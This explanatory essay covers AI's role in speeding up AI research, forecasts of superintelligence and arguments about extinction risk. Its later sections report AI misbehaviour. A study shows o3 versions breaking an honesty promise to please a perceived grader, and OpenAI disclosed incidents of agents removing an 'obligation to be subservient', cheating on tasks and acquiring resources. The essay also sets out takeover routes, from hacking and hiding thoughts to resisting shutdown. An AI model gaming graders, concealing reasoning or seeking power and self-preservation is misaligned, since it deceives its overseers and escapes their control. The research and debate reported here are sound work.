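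Tadepalli applies the same test to a sevenfold acceleration, the figure from his earlier explanation. On his assumptions, Anthropic would sooner lose 98 per cent of its researchers, or 91 per cent of its experiment compute, than give up its best AI models. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would reject both statements. The 98 per cent follows from treating seven times the speed as equal to 49 times the staff. On the same conversion, Cotra's uplift of 10 would be worth 99 per cent of the staff. She more or less accepts this, since she says that Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research so much by hiring any number of people. If the implication seems absurd, that is a reason to doubt the 10, but it doesn't prove the 10 wrong.

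OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30 per cent of the team's compute, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. He converts both answers into an acceleration by a factor of about 1.3, which would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10 to 12 per cent.

This comparison is weaker evidence against the high figures than it seems. The question was about the advantage over GPT-5.2, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 was worth compared with having no AI. It also concerned a different company. But asking people what they would give up makes them picture a real sacrifice, which probably gets more sober answers than asking for a multiple. Tadepalli wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a working week without AI. He might have reported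 that fivefold gain in a survey, even though it came from one unusual burst of work. He also suspects that people who say they are 12 times as productive wouldn't say they are 1,100 per cent more productive.

In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey along these lines, objecting to its small sample, question framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". In a note published the same month about its own survey, METR (2026) called surveys a flawed but useful complement to other evidence. It said their worst fault was that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

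Counts of output don't rely on memory, but they can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic reported that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI, and said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Thomas Kwa of METR, in a post listed among METR's *Notes*, argues that under standard economic assumptions the figure still implies that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive, an uplift well above 1.3.

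### Did reasoning training arrive late?

Another explanation for Anthropic's faster progress involves hardly any help from AI. In 2024 OpenAI began large-scale training of models to reason through problems before answering, rewarding them for correct solutions. In response to METR's report, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's comment thread begun in 2024, compared the two companies' scores on the public version of the capabilities index.

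The best models' rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. If reasoning training caused OpenAI's acceleration and AI assistance caused a separate one a year later, one might expect some company to be improving at four times the original rate. Instead, each company has sped up once, by about the same amount. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't simply be a delayed gain from large-scale reasoning training.

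Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's acceleration that year, so a doubling can evidently happen without them. This argument also fits METR's lower figure for all developers, because the earlier period in that comparison already included OpenAI's faster progress.

METR allowed for part of this, accepting that factors other than AI probably helped start the acceleration and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that AI is the main reason the fast pace has continued. METR's reasons for that conclusion are redacted, so outsiders can't weigh them against nostalgebraist's explanation. Future models should help distinguish the two explanations. If Anthropic got a one-time gain from a new kind of training, its pace should hold at the new level or fall as the easy gains run out, but if AI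 is strengthening its own development, the pace should keep rising.

### How did DeepMind catch up?

A company whose better AI speeds up its research should pull away from rivals with weaker AI. Google DeepMind looked like one of those rivals. In mid-2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that it was no longer a leading laboratory. Tadepalli had also dismissed the company as a contender, almost entirely because he expected better internal models to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead.

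Then DeepMind released its Gemini 4 models, which did very well on benchmarks. Tadepalli has yet to see a good explanation of how DeepMind caught up if its internal models were weaker. He takes its catching up as evidence that help from AI isn't yet critical in determining which company leads.

The inference has weaknesses, one of which he raises. DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, which are the ones that would help its researchers. Google also has enormous computing resources, and a company can catch up by copying ideas that its rivals found first. Still, DeepMind's return shows that a few months of better AI assistance didn't give OpenAI or Anthropic a lead too large to close. This is stronger evidence against an uplift of 10 at those companies than against one of 2 or 3, since a large uplift should produce a large lead quickly.

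### What agents can do by themselves

Other studies give agents AI research tasks and check which ones they complete. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

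OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November follow-up, tracked how much researchers used agents, how much code they changed, how many experiments they ran, and scores on the company's own version of the capabilities index. It also included the survey about giving up compute or headcount. The agents' performance was still uneven.

In September OpenAI reported that agents were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. These gains don't convert directly into faster research. Checking the results takes time, though a failed attempt can still be a useful start. Researchers may also delegate harder tasks as agents improve, so the success rate could understate that improvement. OpenAI expects overall research to speed up less than its measures of activity do.

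Success on well-defined tasks doesn't show that agents can invent anything. A fair test of invention needs a discovery that wasn't in the model's training data, such as one from unpublished research, because otherwise the model could recall the answer instead of working it out.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' work, which avoided relying on overworked anonymous reviewers, whose verdicts vary a lot. These researchers knew their subjects unusually well, but they may have favoured their own approach. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress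 on the questions. Two cases can show that agents fail at some open-ended research, but they are too few to estimate how often.

The study suggests that in mid-2026 agents were much better at building and running experiments than at using them to answer an open question. The physics tests showed a similar weakness. Tests with automatic grading can also overstate agents' engineering ability. METR's *Notes* include a March finding that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed a popular coding benchmark.

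### Why the numbers disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because some estimates measure how much faster researchers work and others measure how much faster models improve. In Cotra's model, researchers who work about ten times as fast make Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast. A 12-fold speedup from a staff poll and a 1.9-fold speedup from a benchmark trend could therefore both be roughly right for the same company.

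The tests of agents working alone are harder to reconcile with an uplift of 10, because the parts of a job that AI doesn't speed up limit the total gain. If choosing questions and interpreting results took a fifth of a researcher's time before AI, and AI didn't speed up either, the uplift couldn't exceed 5, however fast the programming became.

People who believe a higher figure can reply that an agent that fails alone may still help a person who can correct it, and that Anthropic's staff use better models than the ones outsiders had tested. Researchers may also have changed how they work. If an agent can run twenty cheap experiments overnight, they have less need to think hard about which one to run.

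On the public evidence, a two- to fivefold labour uplift looks more likely than a tenfold one. That range fits the figure of 1.4 for all developers, and it fits the main estimate of 1.9 if experiment compute has grown well above its trend. It is also consistent with agents still doing some kinds of research badly. The range could easily be wrong, because METR saw most of its best evidence in documents that nobody outside Anthropic can check, and it thought afterwards that AI explained most of the acceleration.

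## When do forecasters expect superintelligence, and how good is their record?

METR published its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up on 5 November 2026. Within eight days, the AI Futures Project and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had both relied on that estimate to announce much earlier dates for superhuman AI. People have been making dated predictions about AI since the 1950s, so we can check how accurate such forecasts have been.

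### From trends to dates

In the AI Futures Project's model, AI first automates coding and then research taste, the judgement about which experiments to run. Each step speeds up the research that leads to the next. The coding stage ends at a point the group calls Automated Coder, when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The group estimates when that point will arrive by extending trends. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use three: METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can do, the revenue of AI companies, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They prefer uplift because nobody knows what task length would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite length would be enough.

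Their simplest version takes the uplift minus 1, so that no help from AI counts as zero, and assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known author, put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

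The date changes by only 20 months between two very different estimates of the present uplift. It is May 2029 if the uplift starts at 1.2, the top of the range METR found in its flawed second trial, and September 2027 if it starts at 4, the average in Anthropic's April staff survey. A ten-month doubling time would push the date to early 2030.

Much of this is judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the length of task an Automated Coder would have to manage, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That helped move his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, with a 90 per cent chance by April 2030. Eli Lifland, using the same model with his own settings, had a median of January 2030 and didn't reach 90 per cent until October 2070.

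### The November update

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's findings at Anthropic to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of an effect that large by November.

All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher, good enough to replace a company's human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, Kokotajlo gave only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

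The group tried several methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report, as an exponential | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
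| Run the full model and keep only the runs that match METR's figure | February 2027 |

Unlike the full model, most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which could make their forecasts too slow. The group simulated many histories with different values for the unknowns and kept only those in which AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7 in November. Also requiring a multiple of 1.2 in May gave later dates.

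The last method keeps only runs that the group considered very unlikely three months earlier. Such an unexpected observation may mean that the model is wrong, but the observation may also be too high, and METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3. The group tried to find out why its model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. It also published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to change the main result.

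The methods behind the five similar dates draw heavily on figures from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between five independent estimates would be. If Anthropic sped up partly by giving its researchers more chips for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

The forecast is also conditional. The forecasters want an industry-wide pause, and if companies agreed to one, the forecast would no longer apply and no one would learn whether it was right. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is also a slightly lower bar than superintelligence, since it only has to beat the best experts, not greatly exceed them.

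### Patel and Erdil

The AI Futures Project wasn't alone in expecting superhuman AI so soon. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 and plausibly in 2027. He cites METR's findings and Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February.

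Patel argues mainly from mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving famous open problems in about three years, mostly by combining known ideas with great persistence. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI companies hardly need that. They care whether a change makes training more efficient, which they can test, and deep learning has advanced without much new theory. He also cites a friend's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier from ideas that were already known.

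The analogy is good for improvements that a company can test cheaply. It is weaker for those that show up only in large, expensive training runs, because a failed run, unlike a failed proof, can use up a month of chip time. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel also concedes to sceptics that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn. His date for superintelligence therefore depends on automated research quickly giving models those abilities.

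In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, debating him, put the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. His doubt is about the software loop. He doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that better AI would produce something like ten years of progress in six months with a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. Kokotajlo expects problems such as the need for too much data to "melt away" once AI does all the research.

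So the two mainly disagree about the returns to automated research and its bottlenecks, both of which are poorly measured. They agreed that the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge. Even Erdil gives a one-in-five chance of a historic upheaval within about two years.

### What researchers said in surveys

Surveys include people who don't publish forecasts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) found that the median respondent expected an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90 per cent chance by 2075.

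*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The survey gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. A year earlier, the equivalent date was 2060. The median respondent put the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 5 per cent. The mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very high numbers.

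The Forecasting Research Institute got lower figures in a 2022 tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) debated risks to humanity for months. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of AI causing extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The organisers counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, so these figures exclude futures in which billions of people survived but were powerless.

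The newest large survey of this kind, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But they answered around December 2024, before almost all the events that changed Patel's mind. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a more recent survey about policy, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could favour that whether they put the risk at 5 per cent or 50 per cent, so we can infer little from the result about the odds.

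### How wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines would be able to carry out every occupation, instead of every task. The forecast date for a 50% chance was 2116 for occupations, compared with 2047 for tasks. The two dates ought to be close, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Slow adoption doesn't explain the 69-year gap, because the researchers told people to "think feasibility, not adoption", according to *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the results.

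The extinction answers have a similar fault. The median probability was 5 per cent for AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment in any way, but 10 per cent for their doing so because humans were unable to control AI. The second can't be more likely than the first, which includes it. Different people answered each version, so the inconsistency is in the group's results and no individual gave inconsistent answers to the two.

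The Forecasting Research Institute found a bigger effect when it showed some respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities came out nearly a million times lower. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that people who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1 per cent than 5. She also points out that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give similar or somewhat higher figures than those who haven't. These are fair replies to the claim that 5 per cent means almost nothing, but they don't show that people have a stable number in mind before someone asks.

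### Too slow on tests, too fast on everything else

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and careers, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and experts somewhat less, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd sat on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that the best AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

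Forecasters were furthest off in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, some 28 years earlier. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of such a result by December 2027.

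Other records show the opposite error. By September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions, and four had failed. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would soon be obsolete. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) goes back to 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, which instead took 39. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Neither collection can show how often AI forecasts fail, because the first covers only a few prominent claims and the second lists only predictions that have failed or are still open.

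The two records conflict less than they seem to, because recent forecasters mostly underestimated progress in test scores, mathematics and revenue, while the famous failed forecasts were mostly about machines matching people in general or replacing them at work. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster describes a similar split within software. He had expected AI to handle tasks about four times as long when the results were cheap and easy to check, but the true factor was around 20. On ordinary tasks inside AI companies, AI did worse than on METR's tests.

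Forecasters who have predicted AI progress too late on work whose results can be checked should move those dates earlier. Such work could include much of AI research. The record gives less reason to predict an earlier date for AI that beats people at politics or strategy, where predictions of human-level machines have so far been too early.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how superhuman AI might arrive during 2027, which made its predictions easy to grade. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were somewhat later because they included a long tail of slower possibilities. The scenario was therefore not a promise that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027, though some readers treated it as one.

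In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. They raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July, and to a range of 70 to 90 per cent by August. Results varied widely between measures. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 per cent on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly above the forecast, while its valuation was well below.

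At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in chips and staff, its authors estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030. This is a good record for such a specific and widely mocked scenario, though its authors graded it themselves.

In February, the quantity furthest behind the scenario was how much AI helps with AI research, which matters most for an intelligence explosion. The forecasters had lowered their estimate of it so much that their figure for the end of 2025 roughly matched the one they had originally given for the scenario's start. Nine months later, they used METR's report to calculate that the same quantity was five months ahead of the scenario. AI improved a great deal in that time, but such a large swing also suggests that the quantity is hard to measure.

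### Who answers, and whom they listen to

About 15 per cent of the researchers whom Grace's team contacted took the 2023 survey. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would overstate how worried the field is. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the results, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano estimated how large this effect could be. About 40 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something similar. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, the true share would still be about 20 per cent.

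The evidence suggests a smaller bias. The invitation didn't mention risk, and the median was also 5 per cent among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. By contrast, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a self-selected audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a median of about 50 per cent on a nearly identical question before the event began.

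Published individual estimates suffer most from this problem, since people with dramatic views have more reason to announce them. Yoshua Bengio gave an estimate of 20 per cent in 2023 (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). In September 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Christiano then spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

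Forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time for uplift than Anthropic's surveys implied, partly out of deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay in which Patel announced his change of mind. Deferring to well-informed colleagues usually improves a forecast, but it means the agreement of November 2026 contains much less independent evidence than the number of people agreeing suggests. If METR's estimate is too high, many of these forecasters will have been wrong for the same reason.

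### What a 5 per cent chance of extinction means

A probability of extinction from superintelligence is a degree of belief, because nobody has a record of civilisations that built superintelligence. An insurer, by contrast, can say that 1 per cent of certain houses flood each year because it has records of thousands of houses. Someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent probability finds it about as believable as drawing the one black ball from a bag of twenty.

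Such beliefs can still be better or worse. They should obey the rules of probability, which the survey answers about control did not, and they should respond to evidence. A forecaster's other predictions can also show whether events they give a 5 per cent chance happen about one time in twenty. But a good record of predicting next year's test scores is only modest evidence of skill on a question with no precedent.

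Survival to 2100 would barely help show which forecast of extinction risk was right. If a 5 per cent estimate of extinction by 2100 and a 0.4 per cent estimate seem equally likely to be right today, humanity's survival to that date should shift the odds to only about 51 to 49 in favour of the lower one, because both estimates made survival very likely.

People also give probabilities for different events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some wider catastrophe, and that estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond. The same list of estimates runs from near zero to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent. Christiano's estimate of 50 per cent, reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, is the chance of a disastrous outcome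 if developers press ahead as fast as they can. He could give a much lower figure for what would happen if they slowed down without contradicting himself.

Grace defends asking her respondents for these figures, though she doesn't claim they are reliable forecasts. Her reasons are that people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that a government deciding whether to regulate AI is already acting on a guess about the danger. The surveys show that some people working in AI are worried. But they don't establish whether the right figure is 0.4, 5 or 50 per cent, so the reasons behind the estimates deserve more weight than the estimates themselves.

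## Why might humans not survive superintelligence?

Most high estimates of extinction risk rest on some version of the same argument, which has four premises:

1. A superintelligence could overpower humanity.
2. Its goals would differ from what people want.
3. Those goals would favour removing people as obstacles or taking the resources they live on.
4. Nothing would stop it.

MIRI's *The Problem* defends all four and concludes that extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like today's methods. MIRI's research leaders put the chance above 90 per cent unless governments intervene aggressively. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is less sure. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 per cent,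 without claiming precision, and thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will decide whether that happens. He says several basic disagreements are still open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course.

The argument works only if all four premises are true, so doubts about each one add up. If each is 70 per cent likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is 24 per cent likely. Each premise would have to be about 84 per cent likely to reach Irving's 50 per cent, and about 97 per cent likely to reach MIRI's 90 per cent. These figures cover only one route to extinction, so someone who rejects a premise could still expect humans to die out another way.

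The science writer Philip Ball rejects the whole argument in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the AI industry has imposed. Companies may well benefit from making their products sound powerful. But Turing and Good wrote about the danger before there was an AI industry, and MIRI wants the companies to stop.

### Could it overpower humanity?

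Irving thinks an AI system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). Hacking would let it take over computers and move between them. Persuasion would let it get people to act on its behalf. It would also need to conceal its thoughts from humans, which Irving says the most capable models increasingly do. Finally, planning and coordination would make many agents more effective together. He adds that companies deliberately train for very similar skills.

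The list explains how a system might gain power better than it explains how everyone would die. A system could bring down every government without reaching everyone on remote islands and at polar stations. MIRI fills this gap by pointing to the technology a superintelligence might develop. It asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than normal people, and so do about two hundred years' worth of thinking each week. MIRI accepts that experiments would not speed up nearly as much, but expects fast thinkers to need fewer of them. It also describes how self-replicating machinery could kill everyone, without anyone hunting down survivors, by giving off enough heat and waste to make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

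MIRI has less support for its claim that AI vastly outstrips humans at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The Problem* points out that this was false of chess, Go, mathematics and programming. Chess programs, for instance, existed for decades before one beat a world champion. There may therefore be a long period in which AI is dangerous but humans can still defeat it.

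Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argued that AI companies were not very close to building systems that could threaten humanity. That judgement predates the systems of 2026 and now looks mistaken, at least about hacking. It was a claim about timing, since Brookings accepts that developers of superintelligence would eventually have to deal with the risk.

The first premise is hard to reject for a true superintelligence, almost by definition. The open questions are how long the system would take to turn its abilities into physical power, and whether people would notice in time.

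### Would its goals differ from ours?

In this argument, a goal is an outcome that a system keeps steering towards, whether or not the system has feelings about it. The chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning in this sense, because it finds another plan when its opponent blocks one.

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could aim to cure cancer or to win at chess. More intelligence would make it better at reaching its goal but would not make that goal kinder. Some philosophers disagree because they think a sufficiently rational mind would recognise moral truths and act on them. Human experience gives little support for relying on this, since many intelligent people know what is right and do something else.

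However, orthogonality shows only that high intelligence and bad goals can go together. Developers don't choose goals at random, so the second premise needs evidence about what training produces. MIRI mainly argues that training rewards behaviour, and that many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. Evolution rewarded reproduction, but it gave people drives such as a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until they invented junk food. Similarly, a system that developers reward for being helpful might acquire a goal that matches helpfulness during training but departs from it later.

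In an interview with Reed (2026), *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, Irving described a small example he saw at DeepMind. An early model, Sparrow, had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team then trained it to write poetry as well, this good behaviour did not carry over. Sparrow still answered questions politely, but it would readily write horrible racist poems.

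### The reward-seeking experiment

In July 2026, Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deception, worked with OpenAI to publish a study of one way a model can learn the wrong goal. During training, an automated grader scores the model's answers. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

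To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of the same model opposite false beliefs (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to be honest. They used training to instil the beliefs because a capable model might recognise a test if the instructions stated the grader's preference.

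They ran this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So the later version was much more sensitive to the grader's perceived preferences. This sensitivity also trended upward in a separate set of programming tests, on matters as harmless as quotation mark style. The researchers also tested an open model that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

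These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the results don't show how often a model that OpenAI sells to the public would break a promise. Reward-seeking isn't a wish to harm anyone, but a reward-seeker's good conduct depends on a competent grader being present. Højmark and colleagues warn that the model may behave unpredictably when nobody is grading it and, in the extreme case, might try to seize control of the reward process.

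### How much does good behaviour count?

Today's assistants mostly do what people ask and refuse many harmful requests. Developers can also train them to behave better. In a 2025 study, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues trained o3 to follow written rules against deception, and the share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Results like this would be surprising if training usually gave models hostile goals.

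Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long been optimistic for this kind of reason. Irving recalls him arguing at OpenAI, in about 2018, that developers could train a model on good behaviour, scale it up and expect the good behaviour to generalise. Irving thinks this might be right and accepts that better models generalise better, but he objects that the companies rely on it too much. He expects a "phase shift" when models become more capable than the people supervising them, and all the evidence so far comes from before that point.

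MIRI makes the same objection with an analogy. You wouldn't learn much about whether a candidate would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they knew you were watching. A superintelligence that planned to take over would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed. The reward-seeking results give this worry some support, because they show good behaviour that depended on what the model thought its grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues also note that the anti-deception training in the 2025 study generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

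A drawback of the board-game argument is that if good behaviour can never count as evidence of good goals, no test could reassure anyone. Bad behaviour by weak models might not be much evidence about strong ones either, because a weak model may misread an instruction that a stronger one would understand. It is more sensible to give some weight to both good and bad behaviour, and most weight to tests in which a model has a real opportunity to misbehave and no sign that anyone is watching.

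The jump may also be less sudden than Irving fears. AI's abilities are uneven, so people will have to supervise superhuman work in some fields before any system surpasses them in all. They can learn from how supervision fails in those fields, but they can't practice supervising a system that could take control of the world.

Present methods don't reliably produce exactly the goals that developers intend, so the second premise seems likely in its weak form. It is uncertain whether the errors would be large enough to make a superintelligence indifferent to human life, as the strong form claims, and current models provide only indirect evidence.

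### Why a goal might lead to a takeover

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some intermediate steps help with almost any final goal. Money is useful whether a person wants to build a hospital or buy a yacht. For an AI system, such steps include staying in operation, keeping its present goal, and gaining computing power and influence. If people might switch the system off or retrain it to pursue a different goal, they are an obstacle to almost any goal it could have.

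Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks this fear confuses intelligence with human nature. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. In their view, people and other social animals have that drive because evolution favoured it. AI systems did not evolve this way, so they will have it only if somebody builds it in.

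LeCun is probably right that intelligence alone doesn't create a lust for power, but instrumental convergence doesn't require one. Stuart Russell's standard reply is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't otherwise value its own survival.

The reply proves less than it may seem to. A robot that only has to fetch one cup of coffee would gain almost nothing by conquering the world, and trying would delay the coffee. Taking control becomes useful when a system has an ambitious, long-term goal that takes no account of what people would permit. LeCun has proposed building AI with limits of this kind. So the third premise depends on whether developers build systems with open-ended goals.

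Companies face commercial pressure to build agents that can finish long projects despite setbacks. MIRI argues that the persistence that makes such an agent useful would also make it resist interference. Some researchers find it reassuring that training consists mostly of short tasks. Irving doesn't, because a long plan can consist of many short tasks, and gathering resources and keeping options open are ordinary parts of planning well.

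### What OpenAI's agents did

Evidence that agents take such steps used to come mainly from artificial tests. In September 2026 OpenAI began to publish cases from its own operations. One of the first six reports under a new disclosure framework involved an agent removing an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI promised to track such behaviour more closely (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*). In October it disclosed four more cases, which involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

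Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, count the summer's events as support for the book's argument. They say that groups of OpenAI agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, because the agents had ordinary assignments and sought things that help with almost any assignment.

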